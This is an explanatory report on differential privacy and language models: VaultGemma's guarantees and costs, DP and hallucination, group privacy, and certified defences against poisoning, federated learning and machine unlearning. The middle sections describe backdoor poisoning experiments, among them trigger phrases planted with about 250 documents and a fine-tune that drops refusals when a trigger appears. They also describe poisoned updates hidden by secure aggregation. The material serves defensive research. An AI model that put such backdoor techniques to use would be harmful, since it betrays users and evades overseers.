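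### What counts as one record

An epsilon means little without the privacy unit, which defines what counts as one record. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence may be a passage from a book or several unrelated web pages.

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain informally that this means the model essentially does not know a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply one found in many. "Essentially" slightly overstates the protection, since an epsilon of 2 permits a sevenfold change in probability, although the actual change is probably much smaller.

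The guarantee treats each sequence as a separate record, so a person whose medical history fills one sequence gets the stated protection, but someone whose ten-year blog occupies hundreds of sequences does not. Repetition also weakens the protection, because each copy of a document counts separately. Google drew more heavily on some sources than others, and a single document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. DP gives a weaker guarantee for several records taken together, known as group privacy, so an epsilon of 2 for one copy does not hold for seven copies.

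Sinha and McKenna say that user-level protection, which treats everything from one person as one record, would be better wherever the data can be matched to people, but most web text cannot be. Even email is difficult, because a message may quote several people. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) tested user-level DP on the public Enron email archive and left out received and forwarded messages so that each record had a single author. The unit of protection is therefore the author rather than the people mentioned, and the guarantee does not cover a person whom several authors mention.

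### Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model

Because private pretraining is so expensive, most developers who use DP apply it only to fine-tuning. A hospital might use DP-SGD to adapt a public model to patient records. This protects the records and is much cheaper than private pretraining, since the model is already trained on language and needs only modest changes.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues object to calling a model private when only its fine-tuning was private. The model may have memorized personal details during pretraining, and private fine-tuning does not erase them. If the weights are open, an attacker can search for those details for as long as they like. The label is accurate for the fine-tuning data but misleading for the pretraining data, which is nearly all the text the model was trained on. A developer can fairly reply that web text was already public, but the owner of a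 phone number posted by mistake in 2015 may still not want a chatbot to repeat it.

Differential privacy also protects the fine-tuning data less than its name suggests if epsilon is large. Marek and colleagues' membership attacks were nearly perfect against ordinary fine-tuning. On models fine-tuned with DP at an epsilon of 8, the same attacks had an average AUC of 0.73 if the fine-tuning data was unlike the pretraining data and 0.78 if it was similar. New text from the same sources as the pretraining data leaked about as much as text the model had seen in pretraining. A hospital therefore can't assume that its records are safe just because they are unpublished, since leakage seems to depend on whether the model has seen text of that kind.

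The method of attack made a large difference. A simpler attack, which compared the fine-tuned model with the original, averaged only 0.51 and 0.55 in the same two situations. Testing with that attack alone would have made the protection look almost complete.

However, at an epsilon of 0.1 and a negligible delta, the stronger attack averaged AUCs of 0.61 and 0.64, above the limit of about 0.55 set by the definition of DP. If the training was correctly private, something other than membership must have raised those scores. The researchers reported the best result from a range of attack settings, which inflates scores somewhat, and the two groups of records may have differed in other ways. The privacy mechanism may also have contained an error. The scores at an epsilon of 8 are within the DP limit, but they may be inflated for the same reasons.

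### What VaultGemma gained and lost

Google tested VaultGemma for memorization with about 1 million samples of its training data. Given 50 tokens from a sample, the model never produced the next 50, even when the test allowed up to 10% of them to differ. Every earlier Gemma model memorized a detectable amount. If the samples were representative, zero successes in a million means fewer than about 3 sequences in a million are extractable this way. But a model this weak would probably memorize less than a stronger one even without differential privacy, and the test can't detect subtler leaks. The mathematical guarantee is therefore the better reason for confidence, at least for text that appears once.

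The drop in performance from DP is easiest to see in a comparison with two models of similar size trained without it, Gemma 3 1B from 2025 and the largest GPT-2 from 2019. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answers to trivia questions | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag | The most sensible continuation of a text | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
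| ARC-Easy | Answers to school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| BoolQ | Yes or no answers about a passage | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues conclude that private training now yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The table supports this, but some of the scores are less impressive than they look. About 62% of BoolQ's correct answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would match both VaultGemma and GPT-2. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of four-option science questions, VaultGemma scored 26.45, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, and Gemma 3 scored 38.31.

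VaultGemma's largest loss is on TriviaQA, where it answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly as Gemma 3. Each answer depends on a particular fact, and many such facts appear in few documents. Common sense and grammar are spread over billions of sentences, so clipping and noise damage them less.

### Private training and false statements

Ramesh and colleagues examined whether privately trained models hallucinate when they have failed to learn a fact, instead of omitting it or answering "I don't know". They counted a claim as a hallucination if the model's training data did not support it.

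For the fine-tuning experiment, they used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights whose training data is public and ends in 2020. They collected 231 Wikipedia articles on science and 124 on AI that GPT-J could not have seen, mixed them with 20,000 others, and fine-tuned the model to write an article when given its title. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. They then gave each version of the model the titles of the new articles. Another language model split the generated articles into separate claims and checked them against the real ones. The table shows the average percentage of claims that passed.

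| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with DP, epsilon 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with DP, epsilon 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The private versions learned less than those with ordinary fine-tuning. On the AI articles, the version with an epsilon of 8 was no more accurate than the model was before fine-tuning. The gaps in accuracy between private and ordinary versions were modest, between 2.5 and about 6 points, and all were statistically significant except the one on AI articles at an epsilon of 16. The noise added for privacy may not fully explain these gaps, because the private runs also used batches of 4,096 instead of 8. The private versions did keep what GPT-J had learned in pretraining, as their accuracy on 250 older articles was not significantly different.

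Because an automatic checker can be wrong, five graduate students in computer science rated claims from 30 of the AI articles. Among the articles that had scored well, they judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims to be true, compared with 43% for the model with an epsilon of 16. They found that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the other model's. The students agreed with one another fairly well but often disagreed with the checker, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

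The private models also repeated their invented answers. When asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that designs algorithms, the model with an epsilon of 16 described a first-person shooter with various weapons and two types of enemies. The model with an epsilon of 8 described a free-to-play 2D video game. The model with ordinary fine-tuning was also wrong, because it described AlphaEvolve as a tool that generates molecular structures, but it did correctly identify it as scientific software.

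Part of the explanation may be that private training spreads probability across more candidates for the next word. Ramesh and colleagues found that covering 90% of that probability took more tokens in the private models. On unfamiliar subjects, the ranking of the candidates also changed, so a wrong word could become more likely than the right one. A toy model shows how this might happen. It learned statements linking a person, a food and a place by counting which word followed which in 200 examples. Of the 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true. Random noise in the counts gave some weight to pairs of words that had never occurred together, and the more noise the researchers added, the more false statements the model produced.

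Researchers usually judge private language models by perplexity, which can miss a loss of factual accuracy. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and lower is better. Every token counts equally, and most tokens in an article state no fact. Suppose a passage of 50 tokens contains two that state a fact, such as a date. An ordinary model gives each of those two a probability of 0.5 and each of the other 48 a probability of 0.40. A private model gives the two factual tokens only 0.05 each but the others 0.45. The private model has a perplexity of 2.43, against 2.48 for the ordinary model, although it is ten times less likely to get each factual token right. In the study, the model with an epsilon of 16 often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one on science topics while making fewer supported claims. The Enron experiment of October 2026 also measured its success by perplexity,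 so its improvements may or may not extend to factual accuracy, which matters more than fluency in uses such as hospital summaries.

The gap was wider for private pretraining. On the science articles, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims passed, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2, which predates the articles. VaultGemma had probably trained on these articles, yet it did not measurably outperform GPT-2. On the AI articles, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, above GPT-2's 27.7% but below Gemma 3 1B's 51.9%. No model trained without differential privacy matches VaultGemma exactly in size and data. The closest in data is Gemma 2 2B, which used the same mixture and scored 50.3% on the science articles, but it has twice as many weights.

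Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. They invented 30 facts about imaginary places, such as the capital of Zephyria, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 epochs (passes through the data), with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per epoch. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.5. Without noise, one appearance per epoch was enough. With an epsilon of 30, it took 60. At an epsilon of 13 or 6, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch, or 900 times in all. A copy of GPT-2 that started from random weights did worse, needing 30 appearances per epoch at an epsilon of 1,311 and learning nothing at any stricter setting.

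Those thresholds should not be applied to VaultGemma, which learned some facts at an epsilon of 2. The experiment used batches of only 64, so at an epsilon of 13 the noise on each entry of the averaged gradient was about 0.011C, some 9,000 times as much as in VaultGemma's training. The model in the experiment failed because DP-SGD adds noise to every update, whether the update carries one person's secret or something that 60 records have in common. The definition of privacy did not require this failure. It protects one record at a time, and at an epsilon of 13 it places almost no limit on learning a fact found in 60 records.

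## Whether private training stops dangerous knowledge or poisoned data

Differential privacy (DP) limits the influence of every training record, whatever it contains. The limit applies equally to a page with someone's phone number, a page of weapons instructions, and a page that an attacker wrote to plant a backdoor, so no single harmful page can do much harm. For this reason, *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma et al., 2019) proposed DP as a general defence against poisoning. Many defences work only against particular kinds of attack, whereas a DP guarantee holds against even the worst possible attack.

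The argument is sound for one record. Suppose training without an attacker's page has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that writes insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase. If the page fills one training sequence, VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 means that adding it can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million. But an attacker can usually write more than one page, and much dangerous knowledge already appears in many documents.

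### From one record to many

The group privacy guarantee for several records follows from the guarantee for one. Let p be the probability of some outcome when none of the group's k records is in the training data. Adding the first record can raise p to at most e<sup>ε</sup>p + δ. Adding the second can raise that to at most e<sup>ε</sup>(e<sup>ε</sup>p + δ) + δ, which equals e<sup>2ε</sup>p + (1 + e<sup>ε</sup>)δ. After k records, the limit is

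e<sup>kε</sup> · p + δ · (e<sup>kε</sup> − 1) / (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1).

*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) describes group privacy as a linear increase in privacy loss. That is true of epsilon, which becomes k times as large. But epsilon is an exponent, so the limit itself grows exponentially with k, and so does the delta term. The table applies the formula to VaultGemma, which has an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

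| Sequences added | Limit on an outcome that would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance | Limit on an outcome that would otherwise be impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | Under 0.000001% |
| 3 | 0.04% | Under 0.000001% |
| 6 | 16% | 0.0003% |
| 9 | None | 0.1% |
| 12 | None | 46% |
| 13 | None | None |

For a group of 12 sequences, delta is about 0.46, so the formula allows a 46% chance of an outcome that would be impossible without them. At 13, the formula no longer rules anything out, because delta exceeds 1 and no probability can be greater than 1.

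This formula uses only the two published numbers and applies to any private procedure. A calculation designed for DP-SGD can give a tighter bound. The published epsilon of 2 and delta of 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> are one point on a curve, because the same training run also satisfies the definition with a smaller epsilon and a larger delta, or the reverse. A privacy accountant can compute the whole curve for a group directly, using the chance that one, two or more of the group's records land in the same batch.

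Tighter accounting can probably still give a useful limit for a group of 13 sequences, where the general formula gives none. In the worst case, every sequence in the group has a gradient of the full permitted length C, and all the gradients point the same way. Each sequence entered about four of VaultGemma's 100,000 batches, so by a rough calculation the 13 sequences would push the model about 53C in that direction over the whole run. The noise in that direction adds up to a standard deviation of 0.614C × √100,000, or about 194C. The push is about a quarter of that, so the noise would largely hide it.

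### Knowledge that many documents share

Even with the best privacy accounting, private training does little to stop a model from learning hazardous knowledge that appears in many documents. If fifty websites explain a dangerous procedure, the procedure is a pattern in the data, much like a rule of grammar, and a private model that could not learn such patterns would be useless.

Private training might reduce the danger from a rare technical report that nobody noticed in the training data. If the developer knows about the report, deleting it is easier and more thorough. Clipping and noise also make all rare facts harder to learn, whether they are about pathogens or medieval kings. With enough noise, a model may fail to learn even facts that appear dozens of times, as in the experiment with imaginary places, but it then fails to learn harmless ones too.

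The guarantee also limits only the difference between a model trained with a given record and one trained without it, which is the wrong comparison for this purpose. If a model can derive a toxic synthesis from ordinary chemistry, removing the document that spells out the synthesis hardly changes the probability of a dangerous answer. Training can therefore satisfy differential privacy while the model still gives that answer.

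Private training also does not stop anyone from adding the knowledge later. A person who downloads the weights can fine-tune them on the missing documents without clipping or noise.

A privately trained model may be less dangerous simply because it is less capable. VaultGemma and GPT-2 would both be poor assistants for someone trying to make a weapon, though only VaultGemma was trained privately. A developer who wanted a model too weak to be dangerous could train a small non-private one at a fraction of the cost.

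### How many documents an attacker needs

DP looks more promising against poisoning, because an attacker has to put specific records into the training data. How well it works depends on how many records the attack needs. Researchers used to express this number as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. At that rate, an attack on VaultGemma's nearly 13 billion sequences would require about 13 million poisoned ones, which few attackers could supply.

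In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

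The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicated noticeable nonsense. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the model with 13 billion weights.

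A model that writes gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, so the team also tested other backdoors. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. This last backdoor is the most relevant to safety, but the attacker has to tamper with the fine-tuning data, which is harder than putting up a web page.

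Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in the German-switching models, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. They also pretrained no model with more than 13 billion weights, so applying the constant number to the largest current models is an extrapolation.

These experiments used ordinary training, so they do not show whether the attack would survive clipping and noise, but they do show how large a group a guarantee would have to cover. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, enough to fill at least 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. The general formula stopped giving a useful guarantee at 13 sequences. In the rough calculation above, 410 sequences could push the model about 1,670C in one direction, more than eight times the standard deviation of the noise. Any valid accounting method must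 allow for that worst case, so none could give VaultGemma a useful guarantee against a group of this size.

The finding is good news for defenders in one respect, because hiding 410 sequences is at least conceivable, while no practical amount of noise could hide 13 million. By the same rough calculation, four times as much noise would reduce the push to about two standard deviations, which would keep the chance of a one-in-a-million outcome from rising above 1%. But the extra noise would further weaken a model that is already weak for its cost, and an attacker who knew about it could write more pages.

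The developer could also change the privacy unit. If everything from one website counted as one record, the guarantee would be as strong for a site with 250 poisoned pages as for a site with one. But the developer would have to clip each site's combined contribution, which would discard much of what the model could learn from large, useful sites. The attacker could still weaken the protection by spreading the poisoned pages across many sites.

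### From a privacy guarantee to a certificate

For small groups of records, researchers can turn a DP guarantee into a certificate, a proof that a classifier would have given the same answer to a particular input even if an attacker had added or removed up to R training records. The largest such R is the certified radius. Certified accuracy at R is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least R.

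To produce a certificate, a researcher trains many private models on the same data, with fresh random noise each time, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. If the models are telling handwritten sevens from ones, and 90% label an image "seven" and 10% label it "one", the vote can flip only if the expected share for "one" reaches 50%. With an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of zero, one poisoned record can multiply that share by at most e<sup>0.5</sup>, which raises it to 16.5%. Two records can raise it to at most 27%, three to 45% and four to 74%, so the certified radius is 3. With an epsilon of 2, a single record could raise the share to 74%, so there would be no certificate.

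The certificate applies to the vote among privately trained models, so it does not cover a developer who trains and releases just one. That model is a single random draw from those the training could produce, and an unlucky draw may give the wrong answer even without an attack.

Saxena and colleagues improved on this simple calculation in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026). They use the full curve of epsilons and deltas instead of one point on it. They also calculate the effect of each combination of additions and removals separately (R changes have R + 1 combinations), then take the worst. For DP-SGD, they prove that no better certificate is possible without using further details of the model or data.

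Their experiments used MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten training digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They fine-tuned an image model already trained on public photographs, using DP-SGD with batches of 128 and a noise multiplier of 3. By the paper's approximation for such settings, if 99% of the models agree on a CIFAR-10 photograph after eight passes through the data, the certified radius is about 48 images, or roughly one training image in a thousand. Further passes weaken the certificates because the poisoned images can influence the weights on every pass. The certificates also do not cover the public photographs used in the initial training.

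Saxena and colleagues also corrected an error in an earlier certificate based on DP. R records can move the sum of the gradients up to R times as far as a single record can, but a 2023 analysis by Shijie Liu and colleagues assumed that they could move it no further. The earlier certificates therefore overstated the protection they gave.

A backdoor attacker changes the test image as well as the training data, because the image has to contain the trigger. Saxena and colleagues therefore add noise to the test image too and certify against both changes together. This works only if the trigger's change to the image is small.

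Deep partition aggregation provides certificates without DP. It splits the training data into, say, 100 parts and trains one model on each, so each added or removed record affects only one model. If 80 models vote "cat" and 20 vote "dog", an attacker has to change at least 30 votes to produce a tie, so adding or removing up to 29 records cannot change the prediction. The method needs no noise, but each model trains on only a hundredth of the data.

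In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (October 2026), Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, each on a random sample of the training images, and added noise to the images instead of the gradients. On a version of MNIST with only two digits, certified accuracy stayed above 45% when the attacker could alter 2% of the training images and add a trigger to the test image. An earlier method gave no useful certificates when the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training images. The attacker in this test could change each image only by a limited amount and could not change its label.

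The 45% figure is a weak guarantee, because a classifier that ignored its training data and always chose the same one of the two digits would be right about half the time, and nobody could poison it. The certified classifier is more useful than that, because it also classifies many other images correctly, though without a guarantee. But for more than half of the images, the method cannot guarantee a correct answer against an attack of this size.

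None of these methods is close to protecting the pretraining of a chatbot. Developers cannot afford to pretrain a large model a thousand times, and a certificate for one label does not extend easily to a page of generated text. A small classifier that sorts requests into harmful and harmless is a more realistic candidate, especially if its training data includes examples submitted by strangers. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) avoids training many models. It calculates a region that must contain every set of weights the training could produce, given the changes an attacker may make, and then checks how the models in that region behave.

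### Why researchers disagree

Researchers have described differential privacy (DP) both as a defence against poisoning and as no defence, sometimes citing the same experiments. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that Hong and colleagues successfully used DP-SGD as a defence, having noticed that poisoned examples tend to have unusually large gradients that point in unusual directions. Clipping the gradients and adding noise counteract this. Razmi and colleagues read the same work as showing some protection against certain attacks but unpromising results against backdoors. They also cite Jagielski and Oprea, who argued that DP in itself cannot serve as a defence and that DP-SGD's apparent robustness may come from settings other than the noise.

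Razmi and colleagues ran their own tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added a small patch to the corner of half the images in one class and relabelled those images as another class. Without a defence, the patch fooled the CIFAR-10 model 98.1% of the time and the MNIST model every time. Adding more noise in DP-SGD made the backdoor less effective but also made the model less accurate on clean images. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, heavily affected this trade-off, though it has no effect on epsilon.

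They also tested PATE, a private method that trains separate "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and uses their noisy votes to label examples for a final model. It also resisted the backdoor, which they attribute mainly to splitting the data, as partition aggregation does. Half a class is thousands of images, far too many for the mathematical guarantee to cover at ordinary settings, so something else must have stopped the backdoors. This protection is still useful, but an attacker who designs the poisoned examples to withstand clipping may get around it.

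The theory has the same limits. Ma and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to reduce some loss, such as the model's average error on a false answer the attacker wants it to learn. With k poisoned records and a delta of zero, the attacker cannot reduce the expected loss below e<sup>−kε</sup> times its original value. For ten records and an epsilon of 0.1, that limit is 37% of the original, which restricts the attacker substantially. For ten records and an epsilon of 2, it is about two billionths, which is almost no restriction. The attacks they tried did less damage than the bound allows, so DP may protect better than the theory guarantees, though a stronger attack could narrow the gap.

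Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "defence" means. Supporters are referring to a theorem about small groups of records and to the practical benefits of clipping. For example, Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) say in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* that DP makes models more robust because no single data point can affect them disproportionately. Sceptics mean that an ordinary privacy guarantee does not establish that a model is free of backdoors. Sosnin and colleagues more cautiously describe DP as a source of statistical guarantees in limited poisoning scenarios, which fits the evidence better than simply saying that DP is or is not a defence.

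Whether DP helps also depends on the attacker's aim. *Truth Serum* (2022) describes attacks in which planted data makes a model leak other people's records. DP prevents this because it protects each person's data in any dataset, including a poisoned one. But it doesn't rule out a backdoor, so a model can protect every honest contributor's data and still respond to the attacker's trigger.

### Poisoning when nobody can see the updates

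Federated learning gives attackers a more direct route than a poisoned web page. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical round. A server chooses some of the participants, which may be phones or hospitals, and sends them the current model. Each participant computes a gradient on its own data and returns only the gradient. The server averages the gradients, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and updates the model with the result. According to Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, Google uses federated learning with DP to improve the suggestions of its Gboard keyboard.

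A gradient can reveal a good deal even without the raw data. Secure aggregation, a form of secure multiparty computation, shows the server only the sum of the participants' gradients. Before sending anything, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. The table shows the procedure for three hospitals and a single weight.

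| Hospital | True update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 | +17 | | 62 |
| B | 2 | −40 | | +63 | 25 |
| C | −1 | | −17 | −63 | −81 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The server receives 62, 25 and −81, which reveal little about the true updates, but their total is correct because the masks cancel. In practice, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so every masked value is equally likely whatever the true update was. The hospitals repeat this for every weight in the model, using short shared keys to generate the masks.

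If a hospital lost its connection, its masks would no longer cancel and the total would be wrong. To prevent this, each hospital splits its keys into pieces in advance and shares them with the others. If hospital C drops out, a large enough group of the others can combine their pieces to reconstruct its masks, and the server can remove them from the sum.

Secure aggregation hides an attacker's update as well as everyone else's. Defences against poisoned updates usually compare the updates with one another. A method called Krum, for example, measures the distance between every pair and discards the updates farthest from the rest. The server cannot do this if it has only random-looking numbers and their total. If hospital C sent an update of −1,000 instead of −1, the total would fall by 999, and the server might notice that something was wrong but could not tell which hospital was responsible.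 The server might not notice a smaller change.

Zero-knowledge proofs can solve part of this problem. Each participant attaches a proof that its hidden update is no larger than an agreed limit, and the server rejects any update without a valid proof. The server learns nothing else about the update. The proofs add computation and communication to every round, because each participant's proof must cover an update with as many entries as the model has weights, and the server must check every proof. Some schemes reduce this work by checking only random combinations of the entries, which leaves a small chance that an oversized update gets through.

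Limiting the length of each update caps each participant's influence, much as clipping does in DP-SGD. Neither method prevents an update of ordinary length from pointing in a harmful direction, or several colluding participants from adding their influence together. To recognize a harmful direction, the server would need to check more than the update's length, and each further property it checks makes the proofs require more computation.

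Participants can also add noise to their updates for differential privacy. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal note that if they combine this with secure multiparty computation, each participant can add less noise as the number of participants grows, because only the total has to be noisy enough. But Li and colleagues found that noise added for privacy can hide malicious updates from detectors.

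## How machine unlearning works

Machine unlearning is applied to a model that has already learned something its developer wants removed, whereas differential privacy (DP) has to be in place before training begins. Research on unlearning grew out of a legal right to have personal data deleted, and the standard definition still reflects that origin, although much of the interest now comes from people worried about weapons.

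### The right to erasure

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in certain circumstances require a company to delete their personal data. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Ken Liu, 2024) explains that deletion works well when a company stores the data in an orderly form, such as a search index from which Google could remove links. But lawmakers did not have neural networks in mind, and the difficulty of erasing data from them led to the first research on unlearning.

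Whether the right to erasure extends to a model's weights depends on whether they contain personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board, a body of Europe's national privacy regulators, concluded that trained models are not always anonymous, because personal information may remain "absorbed" in their parameters. Regulators have to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The test covers every method that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A chatbot that can recite most of a novel is unlikely to pass, at least for people whose details appear on many websites.

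If a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data, a regulator can order it to delete part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator can order it to delete the whole dataset or even the model, as long as the order is proportionate. The opinion mentions unlearning among the extra safeguards a developer could offer. If people report that a model repeats their data, the developer could try unlearning techniques on the reported text.

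The EDPB's position has since shifted. The law firm analysis *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (Sidley, 2026) explains that the board's July 2026 draft follows the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The same dataset can now be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. By that reasoning, a model's weights might be personal data for the developer, who can search them, but not for a customer who can only query the model.

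The GDPR may also change. According to White (2026), *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data. Cornelißen (2026), *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the position would also let developers train on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". The European Parliament has not settled its own position, so this is not law. If it becomes law, fewer people will be able to demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful.

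### Exact unlearning

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines success by comparison with a model that never saw the data. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the retain set, which is everything in D except F. Training involves chance, such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so training procedure A could produce many different models from the same data. An unlearning procedure U is exact if, for every set O of possible models,

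Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ O] = Pr[A(R) ∈ O].

Unlearning must produce each possible model with the same probability as training on R would. The unlearned model does not have to match any particular retrained model, since two training runs on identical data also give different weights.

Retraining from scratch on R is exact by definition, but it takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Some simple models allow a shortcut. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Cao and Yang introduced the concept of unlearning with methods that use the training data only through a small number of sums. For example, if a model depends on the average blood pressure of 1,000 patients, a hospital can remove one patient by subtracting their reading from the total and dividing by 999. This does not work for neural networks, because each update depends on the weights that all the earlier updates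 produced. Removing one record's contribution would change every later gradient.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce the computation that retraining takes. It splits the data among voting models, as deep partition aggregation does. Suppose a developer divides 100,000 records into 20 shards of 5,000. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the developer retrains one model on the remaining 4,999 records of its shard and leaves the other 19 models unchanged. The deletion is exact and takes one-twentieth of the computation needed to retrain the whole ensemble.

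Slicing further reduces the computation needed for a deletion. The developer might divide each shard into 50 slices of 100 records, train on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving the weights before adding each new slice. To delete a record from slice 40, the developer goes back to the weights saved before that slice was added and retrains from there without the record. If every stage makes the same number of passes over the data, deleting a record from a random slice requires repeating about two-thirds of the shard's training on average. One deletion then takes about 3.4% of the computation of full retraining instead of 5%.

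The savings shrink as deletion requests accumulate, because the requests fall in different shards. Eight random deletions handled together would affect 6.7 of the 20 shards on average. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the speed-up for 39 deletions was only 1.36 times, and accuracy on a measure that allows the model five guesses fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too little data. Starting from a model pretrained on other images reduced the drop to about two points, but SISA cannot then delete anything from the pretraining data.

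This makes SISA a poor fit for large language models, which owe much of their ability to training on as much text as possible. Answering a question would also require running 20 models. Liu suggests a more practical form of exact unlearning, in which a company collects deletion requests and leaves the data out the next time it trains a model. Lawmakers could set a deadline for this. A person might wait a year, but their data would then be completely removed.

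Nobody can confirm exact unlearning from a model's weights alone, so an auditor has to check the unlearning procedure. Different datasets can produce the same model. For example, removing one point from a perfectly straight row of points leaves the fitted line unchanged.

### Certified unlearning

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the definition, requiring the two distributions to be close instead of identical. An unlearning procedure is certified with parameters ε and δ if, for every set O,

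Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ O] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[A(R) ∈ O] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning.

The inequality has the same form as the definition of DP. DP compares a model trained with a record to one trained without it, while certified unlearning compares a model from which a record has been removed to one trained without it. If the original training was differentially private, the model already satisfies the certified definition for any single record, and the developer doesn't have to do anything. VaultGemma, for example, already satisfies it for each of its training sequences, with an epsilon of 2. Bourtoule and colleagues object that a record still contributes something to a private model, while forgetting requires it to contribute nothing.

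DP is also a stronger guarantee than certified unlearning requires. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by finding the most similar stored record. This classifier offers no privacy, but the developer can remove a record completely by deleting it from storage.

For linear models, Guo and colleagues remove a record with a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss on the remaining data to estimate where its lowest point is. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and training minimizes the sum of its squared distances from 2, 4 and 9. The best value is their average, 5. Removing the 9 leaves a loss of (w − 2)² + (w − 4)². At w = 5, this loss has a slope of 8 and a curvature of 4, so the Newton step subtracts 8/4 = 2 from w. The result is 3, the average of 2 and 4, without retraining.

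The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For other losses, it leaves a small error, which can still reveal that the record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which one weight is zero unless a particular record was in the training data. Shrinking that weight from 0.5 to 0.001 brings it very close to the retrained value, but anyone who sees that it isn't zero knows the record was there. Guo and colleagues therefore add enough random noise during the original training to hide the error. The error can grow with each deletion, so a given amount of noise can hide it for only a limited number of deletions.

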